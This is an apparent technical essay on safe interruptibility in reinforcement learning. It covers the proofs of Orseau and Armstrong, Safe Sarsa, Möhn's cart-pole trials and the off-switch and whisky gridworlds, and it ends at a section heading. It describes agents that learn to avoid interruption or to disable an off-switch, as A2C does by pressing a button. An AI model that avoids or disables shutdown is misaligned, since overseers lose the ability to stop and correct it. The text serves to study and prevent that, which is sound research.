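Orseau and Armstrong credit Armstrong's work from 2015 with the first attempt at the problem, which used "compensatory rewards" to remove the bias from a single interruption. Armstrong considered an agent that pursues one goal, u, until its designers send a signal to pursue another, v. To keep the agent from blocking or provoking the signal, he changes its utility at the moment of the switch from u to

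v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the signal is blocked)

E is the agent's expectation. Suppose the agent expects 10 from its old goal if it carries on and 4 from its new goal after the switch. The formula subtracts 4 and adds 10, so the agent receives a bonus of 6 and its expected total is 10 whether or not the switch happens. The bonus is constant once the switch has happened, so it doesn't affect how the agent pursues its new goal.

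In the one-step task, the bonus for stopping a robot that was about to go forward would be 1. In a longer task, the right bonus depends on all the reward the robot would have gone on to collect, which the learner doesn't yet know. Riedl and Harrison add that the bonus must also go to the right states, or the robot might still get more reward by disabling the button.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a further difficulty, which concerns timing. If the bonus equals the value the agent expects once it has reached the point where somebody can press the button, the agent may still have an incentive to avoid that point. The bonus could instead equal the value the agent would expect from avoiding shutdown altogether, but the agent would then be exactly indifferent, which often leaves its choice between options undefined.

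The 2016 method needs no such calculation, because it leaves the reward for every action unchanged. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) nevertheless groups it with methods that manipulate the agent's reward. The grouping makes more sense if it is based on what the methods aim to achieve. One aim the paper lists is "effective disbelief", in which an agent behaves as if some event could never happen, and a safely interruptible agent comes to treat interruptions this way.

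Yudkowsky also describes the 2016 paper's method as a form of compensation, in which the agent is updated after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. This roughly describes the update for the step just before a stop, since Q-learning updates that step's entry using the estimated value of carrying on. But the algorithm doesn't fill in any missing reward, and the entry for "stop" still records a reward of 0.

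### Deleting interrupted episodes

Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that deleting every episode that contains an interruption is also likely to introduce a bias. This bias can change the agent's choice, as a small example shows.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, a and b, and any reward comes one step later. Action b leads to a reward of 1/2, so it is worth γ/2. Action a leads to a reward of 2/3 half the time and to nothing the other half, so it is worth γ/3, and the agent should choose b.

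Now suppose a person interrupts every episode in which a turns out badly, and the designers delete those episodes. In the remaining data, a always leads to 2/3. Its estimated value doubles to 2γ/3, which is more than γ/2, so the agent switches to a. It now takes the action that leads to interruptions, because the data no longer contains the outcomes that caused them. In this example, deletion changes the agent's choice if the person interrupts more than two thirds of the bad outcomes.

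The 2016 method keeps the bad outcomes, which are part of the task, in the agent's data and treats the intervention as the agent's own action.

Off-policy Monte Carlo learning is a more careful repair that keeps all the episodes but changes their weights. After each episode ends, it weights the total reward by how much more likely the target policy was than the behaviour policy to take the actions in that episode. Armstrong proves that this works if θ stays below some fixed limit under 1, and notes that similar results were already known. But the method can fail if θ rises to 1 too quickly.

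In Armstrong's example, the target policy chooses equally between a reward of −1 and a reward of −3, so the correct value is −2. The interruption policy always takes the −3, and in the nth episode θ is 1 − 1/(n log n). The agent never stops taking the −1, but it does so rarely enough that each such episode gets a weight of n log n. If the first one comes in episode 1,000, its weight is about 6,900. An episode with the −3 has a weight of about 1/2, so the −1 episode counts as much as about 13,800 of them. Dividing the weighted sum of rewards by the number of episodes gives an estimate of about −8.4, and dividing it by the sum of the weights gives about −1.1. Such jumps keep happening however long the agent trains, so neither estimate settles at −2. If θ rises more slowly, as 1 − 1/log n, Armstrong proves that both converge to the correct value.

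## Why Q-learning passes, and where the guarantee stops

Q-learning avoids the jumps that spoil off-policy Monte Carlo learning because it never reweights its data. When a robot that people nearly always stop does get to carry a box, Q-learning moves the entry for carrying part of the way towards its target, and the rarity of the event doesn't affect the size of the update.

Orseau and Armstrong prove this formally in Theorem 14 of their 2016 paper. They show that Q-learning's base policy is safely interruptible if the task and the learning rates meet the usual conditions, θ tends to 1 in every state, and the robot's exploration meets a condition they call int-GLIE. Their four-sentence proof depends on the following steps.

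| Step | Content | Borrowed or new |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption 9 | The MDP is finite, the agent can get from any state to any other, rewards have limits, and the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares do not | Borrowed from earlier convergence theorems |
| int-GLIE | The base policy becomes greedy, and the interruptible policy takes every action in every state infinitely often | New, adapted from GLIE |
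| Proposition 11 | Two schedules for ε and θ guarantee int-GLIE | New schedules; the proof of one adapts an argument by Singh and colleagues |
| Lemma 13 | If the learner takes every action in every state infinitely often, its Q-values converge to the optimal ones | Borrowed whole |
| Greedy step | A policy that becomes greedy with respect to those Q-values becomes optimal | Borrowed |
| Match with the definition | The base policy therefore meets the definition of safe interruptibility | New, because the definition is new |

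### Why the interruptions drop out

Lemma 13 does most of the work. It uses a Bellman operator, a rule that turns one table of Q-values into another by replacing each entry with its average target. For Q-learning the operator is

(Hq)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[the highest q(s′, a′) in the next state s′]

where E is the average over the possible next states. The optimal Q-values are the only table that H leaves unchanged. In the warehouse, the new entry for going out is 0 + 0.9 × 10.53 = 9.47, and the new entry for carrying is 2 + 0.9 × 9.47 = 10.53, the same as before.

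Q-learning passes because the formula does not contain θ, *I* or the interruption policy, so the table that H leaves unchanged is the same however often a person stops the robot.

The formula in Lemma 13 of the 2016 paper appears to be missing the discount factor, γ. This must be a slip, since both the paper's update rule for Q-learning and the corresponding equation in Singh and colleagues include it. Without γ, no table for the warehouse would stay unchanged, because the value of sorting would have to be at least 0.6 higher than itself.

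To prove convergence, Orseau and Armstrong quote a general lemma based on the contraction argument. Singh and colleagues extended it in 2000 to cover Sarsa, but Q-learning doesn't need the extension, so the 1994 version is enough for Theorem 14.

### One condition divided between two policies

Under GLIE, the policy the learner follows must explore forever and become greedy in the limit. An interrupted robot can't do both. As θ tends to 1, it almost always stops outside in the rain, however highly it values carrying, so its actual behaviour doesn't become greedy.

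Orseau and Armstrong therefore divide the requirements between two policies. The interruptible policy produces the data, so it has to take every action infinitely often. The base policy remains when the interruptions end, so it has to become greedy.

According to *removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, if designers delete the interrupted episodes, the resulting bias can last forever even if the agent visits every state infinitely often.

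Singh and colleagues also took the step from optimal values to an optimal policy in 2000. They remarked that a learner with a GLIE policy ends up behaving optimally under any algorithm whose estimates stay bounded and converge to the optimal values. In the warehouse example, the correct values of the two actions are about 0.35 apart inside and further apart outside. Once every entry stays within 0.17 of its correct value, the robot always ranks the actions correctly in both states. As its exploration fades, its base policy approaches the optimal one. The only change in 2016 is that the robot no longer carries out the base policy, which is the one that becomes optimal.

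Given the definitions, Theorem 14 clearly follows in a few lines from known theorems. It is less clear whether earlier work had already stated it. The theorems of the early 1990s didn't rule out a stop button that becomes more and more reliable, but they didn't show that such a button could leave enough exploration. Orseau and Armstrong proved that in Proposition 11.

### How reliable the button can become

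The first schedule in Proposition 11 sets ε to c/√n and 1 − θ to c′/√n on the nth visit to a state, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. Suppose both constants are 1, two actions are available in the state, and somebody presses the button on every visit.

For the robot to try a given action at random, three things have to happen. The button has to fail, which has probability 1/√n. The robot then has to explore, which also has probability 1/√n, and it has to pick that action out of the two, which has probability ½. The guaranteed chance is therefore

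½ × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/(2n)

On the hundredth visit this is 0.005. The chances for all visits add up to infinity, so the robot never stops trying the action.

The last inference needs an extended version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma. Under the ordinary lemma, independent events happen infinitely often if their probabilities add up to infinity. The robot's choices aren't independent, because what it learns on one visit affects what it does on the next, so Singh and colleagues used the extended version. Orseau and Armstrong cite the ordinary lemma for this schedule, but the proof they adapt uses the extended one, so the result still holds.

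The sum grows slowly. Over 10,000 visits it guarantees about five tries on average, and more than half of these fall within the first 100 visits. Guaranteeing an average of ten tries takes about 270 million visits.

The figure of five tries applies to a robot that currently prefers to stop. A robot that already prefers carrying will carry almost every time the button fails, or about 194 times in 10,000 visits. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the robot wrongly prefers to stop, for example because its first few boxes earned unusually little.

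Singh and colleagues had let exploration fade faster, with ε = c/n. Their schedule would break the guarantee if the button failed with probability 1/√n. With c close to 1, the chances of a random try would add up to only about 1.3 over the robot's whole life, so the robot might never try the action again.

A designer can make the button more reliable by making the robot explore more. The probability that the button fails and the probability that the robot explores can shrink at different rates, provided that their product shrinks no faster than 1/n. If the button fails with probability 1/n^0.9 and the robot explores with probability 1/n^0.1, the button fails on only 1.6% of presses at the hundredth visit, instead of 10%. But the robot then acts at random 63% of the time when it is free to choose. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee of convergence.

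Their other schedule depends on the time t instead of the number of visits, with ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t. It uses logarithms because the robot may need several unlikely steps in a row to reach a remote state. With square roots of t, each such step would have a chance of about 1/t, and two in a row about 1/t², which has a finite sum over time. Any power of 1/log t has an infinite sum. The schedule based on visits avoids this problem because n stays small for a state the robot has rarely visited, so the robot still explores a lot there.

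Because of the logarithms, the button becomes more reliable very slowly. With c′ = 1, it still fails on about 7% of presses after a million steps.

### The limit ignores the behaviour policy, but the speed doesn't

The time Q-learning takes to converge depends heavily on the behaviour policy. In 1997, Szepesvári, in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, proved that the error after t steps is eventually at most

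B / t^(R(1 − γ))

where B is a constant. R is the frequency of the rarest combination of state and action divided by the frequency of the most common one. The formula applies when γ is above ½ and R(1 − γ) is below ½. The learning rate for each entry must fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the learner must keep visiting all the combinations with fixed frequencies.

Suppose the warehouse robot chooses evenly between its two actions whenever it is free to choose. Without interruptions, sorting and going out each make up a third of its steps, and carrying and stopping each make up a sixth, so R is ½. With γ = 0.9, the exponent is 0.05, and halving the bound takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as many steps.

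Now suppose a person presses the button whenever the robot is outside, and the button fails one time in ten. Carrying falls to one step in 60, and R falls to 1/20. The exponent drops to 0.005, so halving the bound takes 2²⁰⁰ (a 61-digit number) times as many steps. Szepesvári notes that the bound is not tight, so a real learner can do much better.

More recent bounds are far milder. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) considers a learner with a fixed learning rate, chosen for the accuracy the designer wants. The number of steps it needs grows in proportion to 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the share of steps spent on the rarest state-action pair. In the warehouse, 1/μ_min rises from 6 without interruptions to 60 with them, so the bound grows about tenfold. The paper calls this dependence "in general unimprovable".

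*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same dependence in a bound whose main term is proportional to

1 / (μ_min × (1 − γ)⁴ × δ²)

where δ is the largest error the designer will accept in any entry. Halving that error takes four times as many steps.

None of these bounds covers a button whose reliability rises to 1. The share of steps spent carrying then tends to zero, and so do R and μ_min. *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) points out that the general bound becomes vacuous when μ_min is zero, which happens if the behaviour policy rules out some actions. Szepesvári had seen a related difficulty for a learner that gradually gives up its worse actions. He expected the same rates to hold there, with nearly the same proof, but his formula gives no guarantee when R is zero.

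How well the robot learns also depends on which actions are missing from the data. The 2022 paper notes that data from an expert who avoids bad actions can be more informative than its μ_min suggests. A person who stops only bad actions may therefore do little harm to the robot's learning. The warehouse case is less favourable because the person stops the robot from carrying boxes, which is the best action.

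Most proofs about speed also assume a fixed behaviour policy, but real learners change theirs as they learn. In *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, Nanda and Chen (2025) gave the first analysis of speed with a changing policy under minimal assumptions. Their learner sometimes acts at random and otherwise favours actions with high Q-values, without always choosing the highest. They found that the number of steps still grows with 1/δ², as with a fixed policy, but depends more heavily on how much the learner explores.

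Nanda and Chen's main results keep random exploration constant, so every action always has at least some fixed probability. Under the 2016 schedule, that minimum falls to zero. They also report that, as far as they know, nobody had analysed ε-greedy Q-learning over finite time. The learner in Theorem 14 is ε-greedy, so to their knowledge nobody had proved how fast it learns, even without a stop button.

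### When the Q-values don't fit in a table

Theorem 14 requires a table with a separate entry for every action in every state. A robot with a camera has far too many states for such a table. It has to use function approximation, calculating its Q-values from a smaller set of adjustable numbers, often the weights of a neural network. Correcting one Q-value then changes others, and the contraction argument no longer guarantees convergence.

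In 1995, Leemon Baird published the best-known example of what can go wrong. In its usual textbook form, it has seven states and every reward is 0, so every correct value is 0, which the learner could represent exactly. The learner evaluates a policy that always moves to the seventh state, but the behaviour policy moves there only one time in seven. From most starting points, the learner's weights grow without limit.

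Interruptions can have the same effect in a smaller example. Suppose the robot makes one trip after another. At the door, its only action is to go out. Outside, it can carry or stop, and either action ends the trip. All rewards are 0. The program uses one adjustable number, *w*, for two estimates. It estimates the value of going out as *w* and the value of carrying as 2*w*. It keeps a separate entry of 0 for stopping. Let *w* start at 1, with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1.

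When the robot goes out, the target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so *w* rises from 1 to 1.08. When the robot carries a box, the target is 0, which is 2*w* below the estimate. The standard update doubles this correction because the estimate for carrying changes twice as fast as *w*, so *w* falls by 0.1 × 2 × 2*w*, or 40%. Stopping doesn't change *w*.

If the robot carries a box on every trip, each trip multiplies *w* by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.65, and *w* shrinks towards the correct value of 0. If a person stops nine trips out of ten, ten trips multiply *w* by 1.08¹⁰ × 0.6 = 1.30, so the estimates grow by 30% every ten trips without limit. With a table, the same interruptions would only slow learning, because updating the entry for going out wouldn't affect the entry for carrying.

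A rising θ makes this worse. The learner may do well while the button often fails, then diverge once uninterrupted trips become too rare to correct *w*.

Neural networks add a problem that Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup called "extrapolation error" in 2019. A network returns a Q-value even for actions that hardly appear in its data, and some of these estimates will be much too high. Q-learning's target uses the highest Q-value in the next state, so it tends to select the overestimates and pass them on to earlier states. A learner that can act freely will eventually try the overrated action and find that it is poor. Fujimoto and his colleagues studied learners that had to use a fixed set of data from another agent, and found that standard off-policy algorithms could do far worse than that agent. A robot that people nearly always stop is in a similar position, since it rarely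 gets to test its estimates.

In 2000, Singh and colleagues wrote that algorithms that learn from the path the agent actually follows seemed to work better with function approximation, and they gave this as one reason to study on-policy methods. Off-policy learning keeps interruptions from distorting values stored in a table, but it makes the learner less stable when those values are approximated by a function instead.

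Researchers have made theoretical progress on this problem, but under strong assumptions. Nanda and Chen describe a recent analysis of Q-learning with linear function approximation, where each Q-value is a weighted sum of features and the behaviour policy changes during learning. The analysis assumes that under every policy, the learner would visit every state with at least some minimum frequency. An interruption policy that keeps a robot indoors violates this assumption.

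### Möhn's cart-pole trials

In *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning* (2017), Richard Möhn tested how interruptions affect the two algorithms in practice. He used cart-pole, a standard task in which a program balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. In the interrupted version, the episode ended with a reward of 0 whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units to the right of the centre. If the learner avoided interruptions, the cart should spend more time on the left.

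Möhn trained each algorithm with and without interruptions, running at least 156 rounds in each condition. Each round started from scratch and lasted 200 episodes of up to 500 steps. He recorded the cart's position at every step.

| Algorithm | Mean position, interrupted | Mean position, uninterrupted | Shift to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.160 | −0.074 | 0.087 |
| Sarsa(λ) | −0.116 | −0.056 | 0.060 |

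Sarsa(λ) is a version of Sarsa that also passes each update back to earlier steps. Q-learning shifted further left than Sarsa(λ), although the 2016 paper classifies Q-learning as safely interruptible and Sarsa as not. The sizes of the two shifts aren't directly comparable, because Möhn used a discount factor of 0.999 for Q-learning and 0.99 for Sarsa(λ).

Part of the leftward tendency comes from the measurement. An interrupted cart never spends time beyond 1.0, so Möhn also ignored everything an uninterrupted cart did after crossing that line. This makes the two cases easier to compare, but it removes more time on the right than on the left. Möhn therefore expected some asymmetry even without interruptions. Positions also varied less with interruptions. The standard deviation for Q-learning was 0.39 with interruptions and 0.49 without.

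Möhn had already withdrawn one conclusion. *Outdated*, the first version of the notebook, had reported that interruptions made Sarsa(λ) spend four to six times as many steps on the left, and Q-learning two to three times as many. But the figures varied greatly between runs, and in some runs the interrupted learner spent more time on the right than the uninterrupted one.

Armstrong also found a flaw in the method. The first version left out the time an uninterrupted cart spent beyond 1.0, but started counting again when the cart came back. Even a learner that ignored interruptions could therefore have seemed to prefer the left. Möhn, posting as rmoehn on LessWrong, reported that after a correction it was "not obvious that interruptions push the cart to the left". The revised notebook used ten times as much data and ended with a list of questions instead of a firm conclusion.

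Even a clear shift to the left wouldn't have contradicted Theorem 14. The interruptions in these trials ended the episode, whereas those in the 2016 paper switch the agent to another policy and let the task continue. When the learner crossed the line, it lost all the reward it could still have earned in that episode, and this loss was part of the environment. The optimal policy for that environment takes the line into account, so a perfect Q-learner would learn to avoid crossing it.

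The learners also fell outside the theorem because they used function approximation, they explored on a constant 10% of steps, and their interruptions followed no schedule of rising θ. Möhn suggested a test closer to the theorem's conditions as future work, with a switch of policy, a rising θ and a falling ε.

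## Why Sarsa fails, and how it is repaired

Interruptions don't change Q-learning's average target, but they can change Sarsa's, because it uses the next action the agent takes, and during an interruption someone else chooses that action. Orseau and Armstrong first prove, without considering learning, that the policy that earns the most reward under interruptions can be the wrong one once the interruptions end. They then prove that Sarsa learns that policy.

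### A counterexample with two states

The example has two states, s₁ and s₂, two actions, a and b, and a discount factor of 0.5. In s₁, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to s₂, while b gives 0.9 and leaves the agent in s₁. In s₂, a gives 1 and b gives 0. Interruptions happen only in s₂, where they force the agent to take b.

Without interruptions, an agent that always takes a earns 1 on every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. An agent that stays in s₁ by always taking b earns 0.9 on every step, which is worth 1.8. Taking a is therefore better by 0.2.

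Now suppose an interruption happens in s₂ with probability θ. An agent in s₁ that tries to take a every time still earns 1 on the first step. On the second step, it earns 1 only with probability 1 − θ, and this reward counts half. From the third step on, it can't earn more than 1 per step, which is worth at most 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The total is at most

1 + 0.5 × (1 − θ) + 0.5 = 2 − 0.5θ

This is below 1.8 whenever θ is above 0.4. Orseau and Armstrong use a θ of at least 0.5, where the limit is 1.75.

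The bound holds regardless of where the actions in s₂ lead, because it counts only one interruption and assumes the best possible outcome afterwards. The true value is lower. For example, if both actions in s₂ lead back to s₁, always trying to take action a is worth 2 − ⅔θ, and staying in s₁ becomes better once θ passes 0.3. The figures below assume this layout.

Orseau and Armstrong call the base policy that collects the most reward under continuing interruptions "int-optimal". Here that policy takes b in s₁ forever and never enters s₂, so nobody interrupts it.

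### Why the loss never fades

Safe interruptibility requires the gap in value between the optimal policy and the base policy to shrink to zero, with both starting from the agent's current state. The int-optimal agent is always in s₁. From there, the optimal policy is worth 2 and the int-optimal policy is worth 1.8, so the gap is 0.2 at every step. The average gap is also 0.2, so the policy fails even the weaker version of the definition (Theorem 8).

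More data wouldn't help, because the gap doesn't come from estimation error. The int-optimal policy is exactly right for an agent that people will keep interrupting. A different schedule for θ wouldn't help either. The designer can choose how θ rises, but the definition requires it to tend to 1, so a slower schedule only delays the point at which θ passes 0.5 for good and the agent switches to b.

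One counterexample is enough for the theorem because the definition has to hold for every way of interrupting the agent. In some other tasks, the same interruptions would lower the value of a without changing which action is best. For example, if b earned 0.5 in s₁, staying there would be worth 1, while trying to take a would be worth at least 4/3 even with θ at 1.

### What Sarsa learns

Theorem 15 extends the failure from the int-optimal policy to Sarsa. Once Sarsa's exploration has faded, its average target for taking action a in state s is

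r(s, a) + γ × E[θ I(s′) × (average Q-value in s′ under π^INT) + (1 − θ I(s′)) × (highest Q-value in s′)]

where E averages over the possible next states s′. All three parts of the interruption scheme appear in the formula: the initiation function I, the bound θ and the interruption policy π^INT. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the corresponding operator is a contraction, apart from a disturbance that shrinks to zero as exploration fades. Sarsa's table therefore converges to the values of the interruptible policy.

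As θ tends to 1, the two algorithms arrive at these tables:

| Entry | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| a in s₁ | 2 | 1.45 |
| b in s₁ | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| a in s₂ | 2 | 1.9 |
| b in s₂ | 1 | 0.9 |

Sarsa still ranks a above b in s₂. Its mistake is in s₁, where it values a at 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45 because an interrupted agent always takes b next. Its base policy therefore stays in s₁, like the int-optimal policy.

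Unlike the int-optimal policy, Sarsa explores, so it occasionally visits s₂. The gap there is only 0.1, since the base policy earns 1 before it returns to s₁ and stays. But these visits become rarer as exploration decreases, so the average gap still tends to 0.2.

Sarsa fails only if it learns while people are interrupting it. Orseau and Armstrong note that a designer could first train Sarsa to the optimal policy without interruptions, then add the stop button to the finished policy. They set this option aside because they want to interrupt agents that keep learning and adapting to a changing environment.

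### Comparison with the 2000 example

The same effect occurs in the corridor from Singh and colleagues, where heavy exploration makes the left end better than the right. In both examples, the action that is best for an undisturbed agent leads to a state where the agent often can't do what it prefers. If this happens often enough, the loss outweighs the action's advantage. In both, an on-policy learner settles on the policy that is best under the disturbance.

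The 2016 definition can also be used to measure the loss in the corridor. Suppose an agent learns to go left while exploring on half of its steps, then stops both exploring and learning. It earns 15 on every second step, which gives a value of 71.1 from the middle, compared with 75.8 for going right. The loss is about 6%, compared with 10% in the two-state example.

The examples differ in where the unwanted actions happen. The corridor agent explores in every state, so it can only choose where exploring reduces its reward least. In the 2016 example, interruptions happen only in s₂, so the agent can avoid them by staying in s₁. Therefore only the 2016 example shows an agent learning to avoid interruption.

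Exploration and interruption also differ in how the unwanted actions arise. Singh and colleagues attach fixed probabilities to the ranks of the actions, so the agent takes its top-ranked action most often. An interruption forces the agent to take b, however it ranks that action. Sarsa recovers if exploration fades, but the disturbance from interruptions gets stronger because θ has to rise.

Handling these differences required little new mathematics. For a constant θ, Sarsa values the next state by a weighted average of the interruption policy's average Q-value and the highest Q-value. The theory of generalised MDPs already covered averages with fixed weights.

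The argument needs one more step when θ rises over time. The 2016 proof defines Sarsa's limit using a θ that is still changing, but one can use the table for θ = 1 instead. The resulting error shrinks to zero, which the convergence lemma from 2000 allows. Theorem 15 therefore also follows in a few lines from known results, given the definitions and the two-state example.

Singh and colleagues had even stated the reverse of Theorem 8. They pointed out that the best ranking of actions for an unconstrained agent can be wrong for one that must keep exploring, while Theorem 8 shows that the best policy under a disturbance can be wrong when there is no disturbance. But their 2000 paper gave no reason to count this mismatch as a failure of Sarsa.

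### Safe Sarsa

Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by changing one term in its target:

target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is drawn from the base policy in s′

"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls the repaired rule Safe Sarsa. When nobody interrupts, the agent's next action comes from the base policy, so the rule is ordinary Sarsa. During an interruption, the learner computes its update target with an action sampled from the base policy instead of the forced one.

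Safe Sarsa uses the action drawn from the base policy only in the update target. Suppose the base policy draws a in s₂, but an interruption forces b. The learner uses Q(s₂, a) to update the entry for the previous step. On the next update, it has to change Q(s₂, b), because the agent carried out b, for the same reason that a Q-learner has to record executed actions. A program for Safe Sarsa must therefore keep track of both actions. One simple way is to let the base policy choose an action on every step, store that choice, and then let the interruption override it.

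Theorem 17 states that Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible under the same conditions as Q-learning, including int-GLIE. The average target is now

r(s, a) + γ × E[average Q-value in s′ under the base policy]

This is the average target of Sarsa without interruptions, so θ, I and π^INT do not affect the final Q-values. As the base policy becomes greedy, the average Q-value under it approaches the highest Q-value, and the Q-values converge to the optimal ones.

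The paper briefly adapts its earlier proofs and leaves some details to the reader. One is showing that the Q-values don't grow without limit. If they did, the effect of fading exploration might not vanish. Singh and colleagues had shown this for Sarsa by comparing it with two hypothetical learners that update the same entries in the same order. One uses the highest Q-value in the next state and the other the lowest. Both converge, and Sarsa's values always lie between theirs. The argument also works for Safe Sarsa, because the Q-value of any action it might draw lies between the highest and the lowest.

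If ε stays constant, Safe Sarsa learns the values of an agent that is never interrupted but keeps exploring. In the two-state example, it would also prefer to stay in s₁ if ε were above 0.6, because the agent would then take b in s₂ at random more than 30% of the time. On the cliff, it would keep away from the edge for as long as it explored, as Sarsa does. A designer who wants a robot to be careful about its own random moves, but to learn as if no one would interrupt it, has a reason to choose Safe Sarsa over Q-learning.

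The repair requires a target with a next action to replace. Policy-search methods adjust the policy directly, and many judge it by the total reward it collects, which interruptions reduce. Orseau and Armstrong write that it is unclear whether all algorithms can be repaired easily, and give policy search as their example. *AI Safety Gridworlds* credits their 2016 paper with a broader result, that policy gradient, a form of policy search, is not safely interruptible either and that a simple modification sometimes fixes on-policy algorithms. However, the 2016 paper proves the failure and the repair only for Sarsa.

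### Expected Sarsa under the base policy

Safe Sarsa draws one action from the base policy. Expected Sarsa, which averages the next state's Q-values over a policy, can use the whole base policy at once. Suppose the Q-values in s₂ are 2 for a and 1 for b, θ is 0.9, and the base policy takes a with probability 0.95. The rules then give these targets for taking a in s₁:

| Rule | Possible targets | Average target |
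|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 2 with probability 0.095, 1.5 with probability 0.905 | 1.55 |
| Safe Sarsa | 2 with probability 0.95, 1.5 with probability 0.05 | 1.975 |
| Expected Sarsa, base policy | 1.975 | 1.975 |
| Expected Sarsa, interruptible policy | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Q-learning | 2 | 2 |

Safe Sarsa and Expected Sarsa under the base policy have the same average target, so they converge to the same Q-table. Expected Sarsa removes the variation that comes from sampling an action, but requires looking up every action's Q-value in the next state.

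Whether Expected Sarsa is safely interruptible depends on which policy it averages over. In 2009, van Seijen and colleagues used the behaviour policy. With interruptions, that is the interruptible policy, so their version would fail in the same way as Sarsa.

The older way to make Sarsa learn off-policy was to use importance-sampling weights, as off-policy Monte Carlo learning does. In s₂, a greedy base policy always takes a, but the interruptible policy takes it only with probability 1 − θ. The weight for a would be 1/(1 − θ), or 10 when θ is 0.9 and 100 when θ is 0.99, and would grow without limit as the button became more reliable. Safe Sarsa and Expected Sarsa need no such weights because they get the next action from the base policy instead of the data.

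Precup, Sutton and Singh published a close relative of the repair in 2000. Their algorithm, tree-backup, learns about one policy from data produced by another. *Multi-Step Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes its one-step form as Expected Sarsa under the target policy. The behaviour policy, which produces the data, can change over time and depend on the past, and the learner doesn't have to know what it is. Interruptions by a person with a stop button fit this description well. However, tree-backup was originally a method for evaluating a given policy, whereas Theorem 17 concerns a base policy that improves during learning.

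Tree-backup also extends the repair to targets that cover several steps, which Theorem 17 doesn't address. These targets include rewards from forced actions after an interruption has started. Tree-backup weights whatever follows an action by the target policy's probability of taking that action. If the base policy takes b in s₂ only 5% of the time, whatever follows a forced b gets a weight of 5%, and the table's value for a gets the other 95%.

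### Whether Safe Sarsa is on-policy

Safe Sarsa is off-policy by the usual definition when people interrupt it, because it estimates the value of the base policy from data that the interruptible policy produced. Singh and colleagues define an off-policy algorithm slightly differently, as one that may base its updates on hypothetical actions that the agent didn't carry out. Safe Sarsa does this whenever the action it draws differs from the forced one.

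Langlois and Everitt nevertheless classify the same update as on-policy, under the name "virtual Sarsa". They point out that it takes the next action from the agent's current policy, so the update doesn't have to search for the action with the highest Q-value. This saves little work if the base policy is ε-greedy, because the agent needs the same search to choose its actions. It could save more if the program stored the policy separately from the Q-values and had very many actions to compare.

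The disagreement is about which policy counts as the agent's own. If it is the base policy, Safe Sarsa is on-policy, because it learns the value of that policy, exploration included. If it is the policy the agent carries out, Safe Sarsa is on-policy only until the agent is interrupted.

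## Whether off-policy learning is the property that matters

The simplest explanation of the 2016 result is that Q-learning passes because it is off-policy, while Sarsa fails because it is on-policy. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Orseau co-wrote in 2017, explains that off-policy algorithms are safely interruptible because they are indifferent to the behaviour policy. Everitt, another co-author of that paper, disagreed four years later, when he and Langlois wrote that the division between on-policy and off-policy learning is "not predictive" of how a learner adapts when something changes its actions.

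### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* tests the explanation in two small grids. In the off-switch environment, an agent walks through a corridor to a goal. It receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and −1 for each step. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. On one cell of the corridor, the environment interrupts the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends. The agent can prevent this by first detouring to step on a button.

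An interrupted episode earns about −100, so an agent that skips the button averages less than −25 per episode. An agent that presses it always reaches the goal and loses only a few points to the detour. The designers still want the agent to leave the button alone, so they judge it by a second score that it never sees. This score equals the reward on episodes without an interruption, where the detour loses points and gains nothing. They concede that the score only approximates the 2016 definition.

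In the whisky and gold environment, the agent's own choice leads to the unwanted actions. Reaching the gold gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode. Drinking a flask of whisky on the way adds 5, but it raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so the agent then takes random actions most of the time. This wandering reduces its reward by more than 5, so the agent should walk around the flask.

An off-policy learner ignores the reward it loses by wandering after it drinks the whisky. It learns "what is the best policy if it could be followed", and under that policy the agent drinks the whisky and then walks straight to the gold. Off-policy learning should therefore help in the off-switch environment but do harm in the whisky environment.

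The experiments used two deep reinforcement learning algorithms. Rainbow is an off-policy extension of Q-learning, and A2C is an on-policy policy-gradient method. The researchers trained each for a million steps from 20 random starting points and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, while A2C learned to press the button. Pressing it made a difference of only 4 points in the plotted scores.

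A2C doesn't use ε-greedy exploration, so the whisky could not have raised its exploration rate. The researchers instead compared Rainbow's usual Q-learning update with a Sarsa update. The Q-learning version drank the whisky, and the Sarsa version learned to avoid it. This is better evidence than the comparison with A2C, because A2C and Rainbow differ in many ways besides being on-policy or off-policy.

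But Rainbow needed two adjustments to behave as the theory predicted. An interrupted agent might try to go left while the environment makes it go "up", which leaves it where it is. The researchers had to make Rainbow update the value of "up", the action executed. If it had updated "left", the action intended, the stops would have counted against going left, as in the earlier one-step example. Either way, Rainbow's target would have used the highest next Q-value.

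They also shortened Rainbow's target, which normally adds up the rewards from several steps before it uses a Q-value. With three steps, the target partly reflected the behaviour policy, because some of those rewards followed actions that the agent had taken at random while drunk. The agent therefore quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

### A model of modified actions

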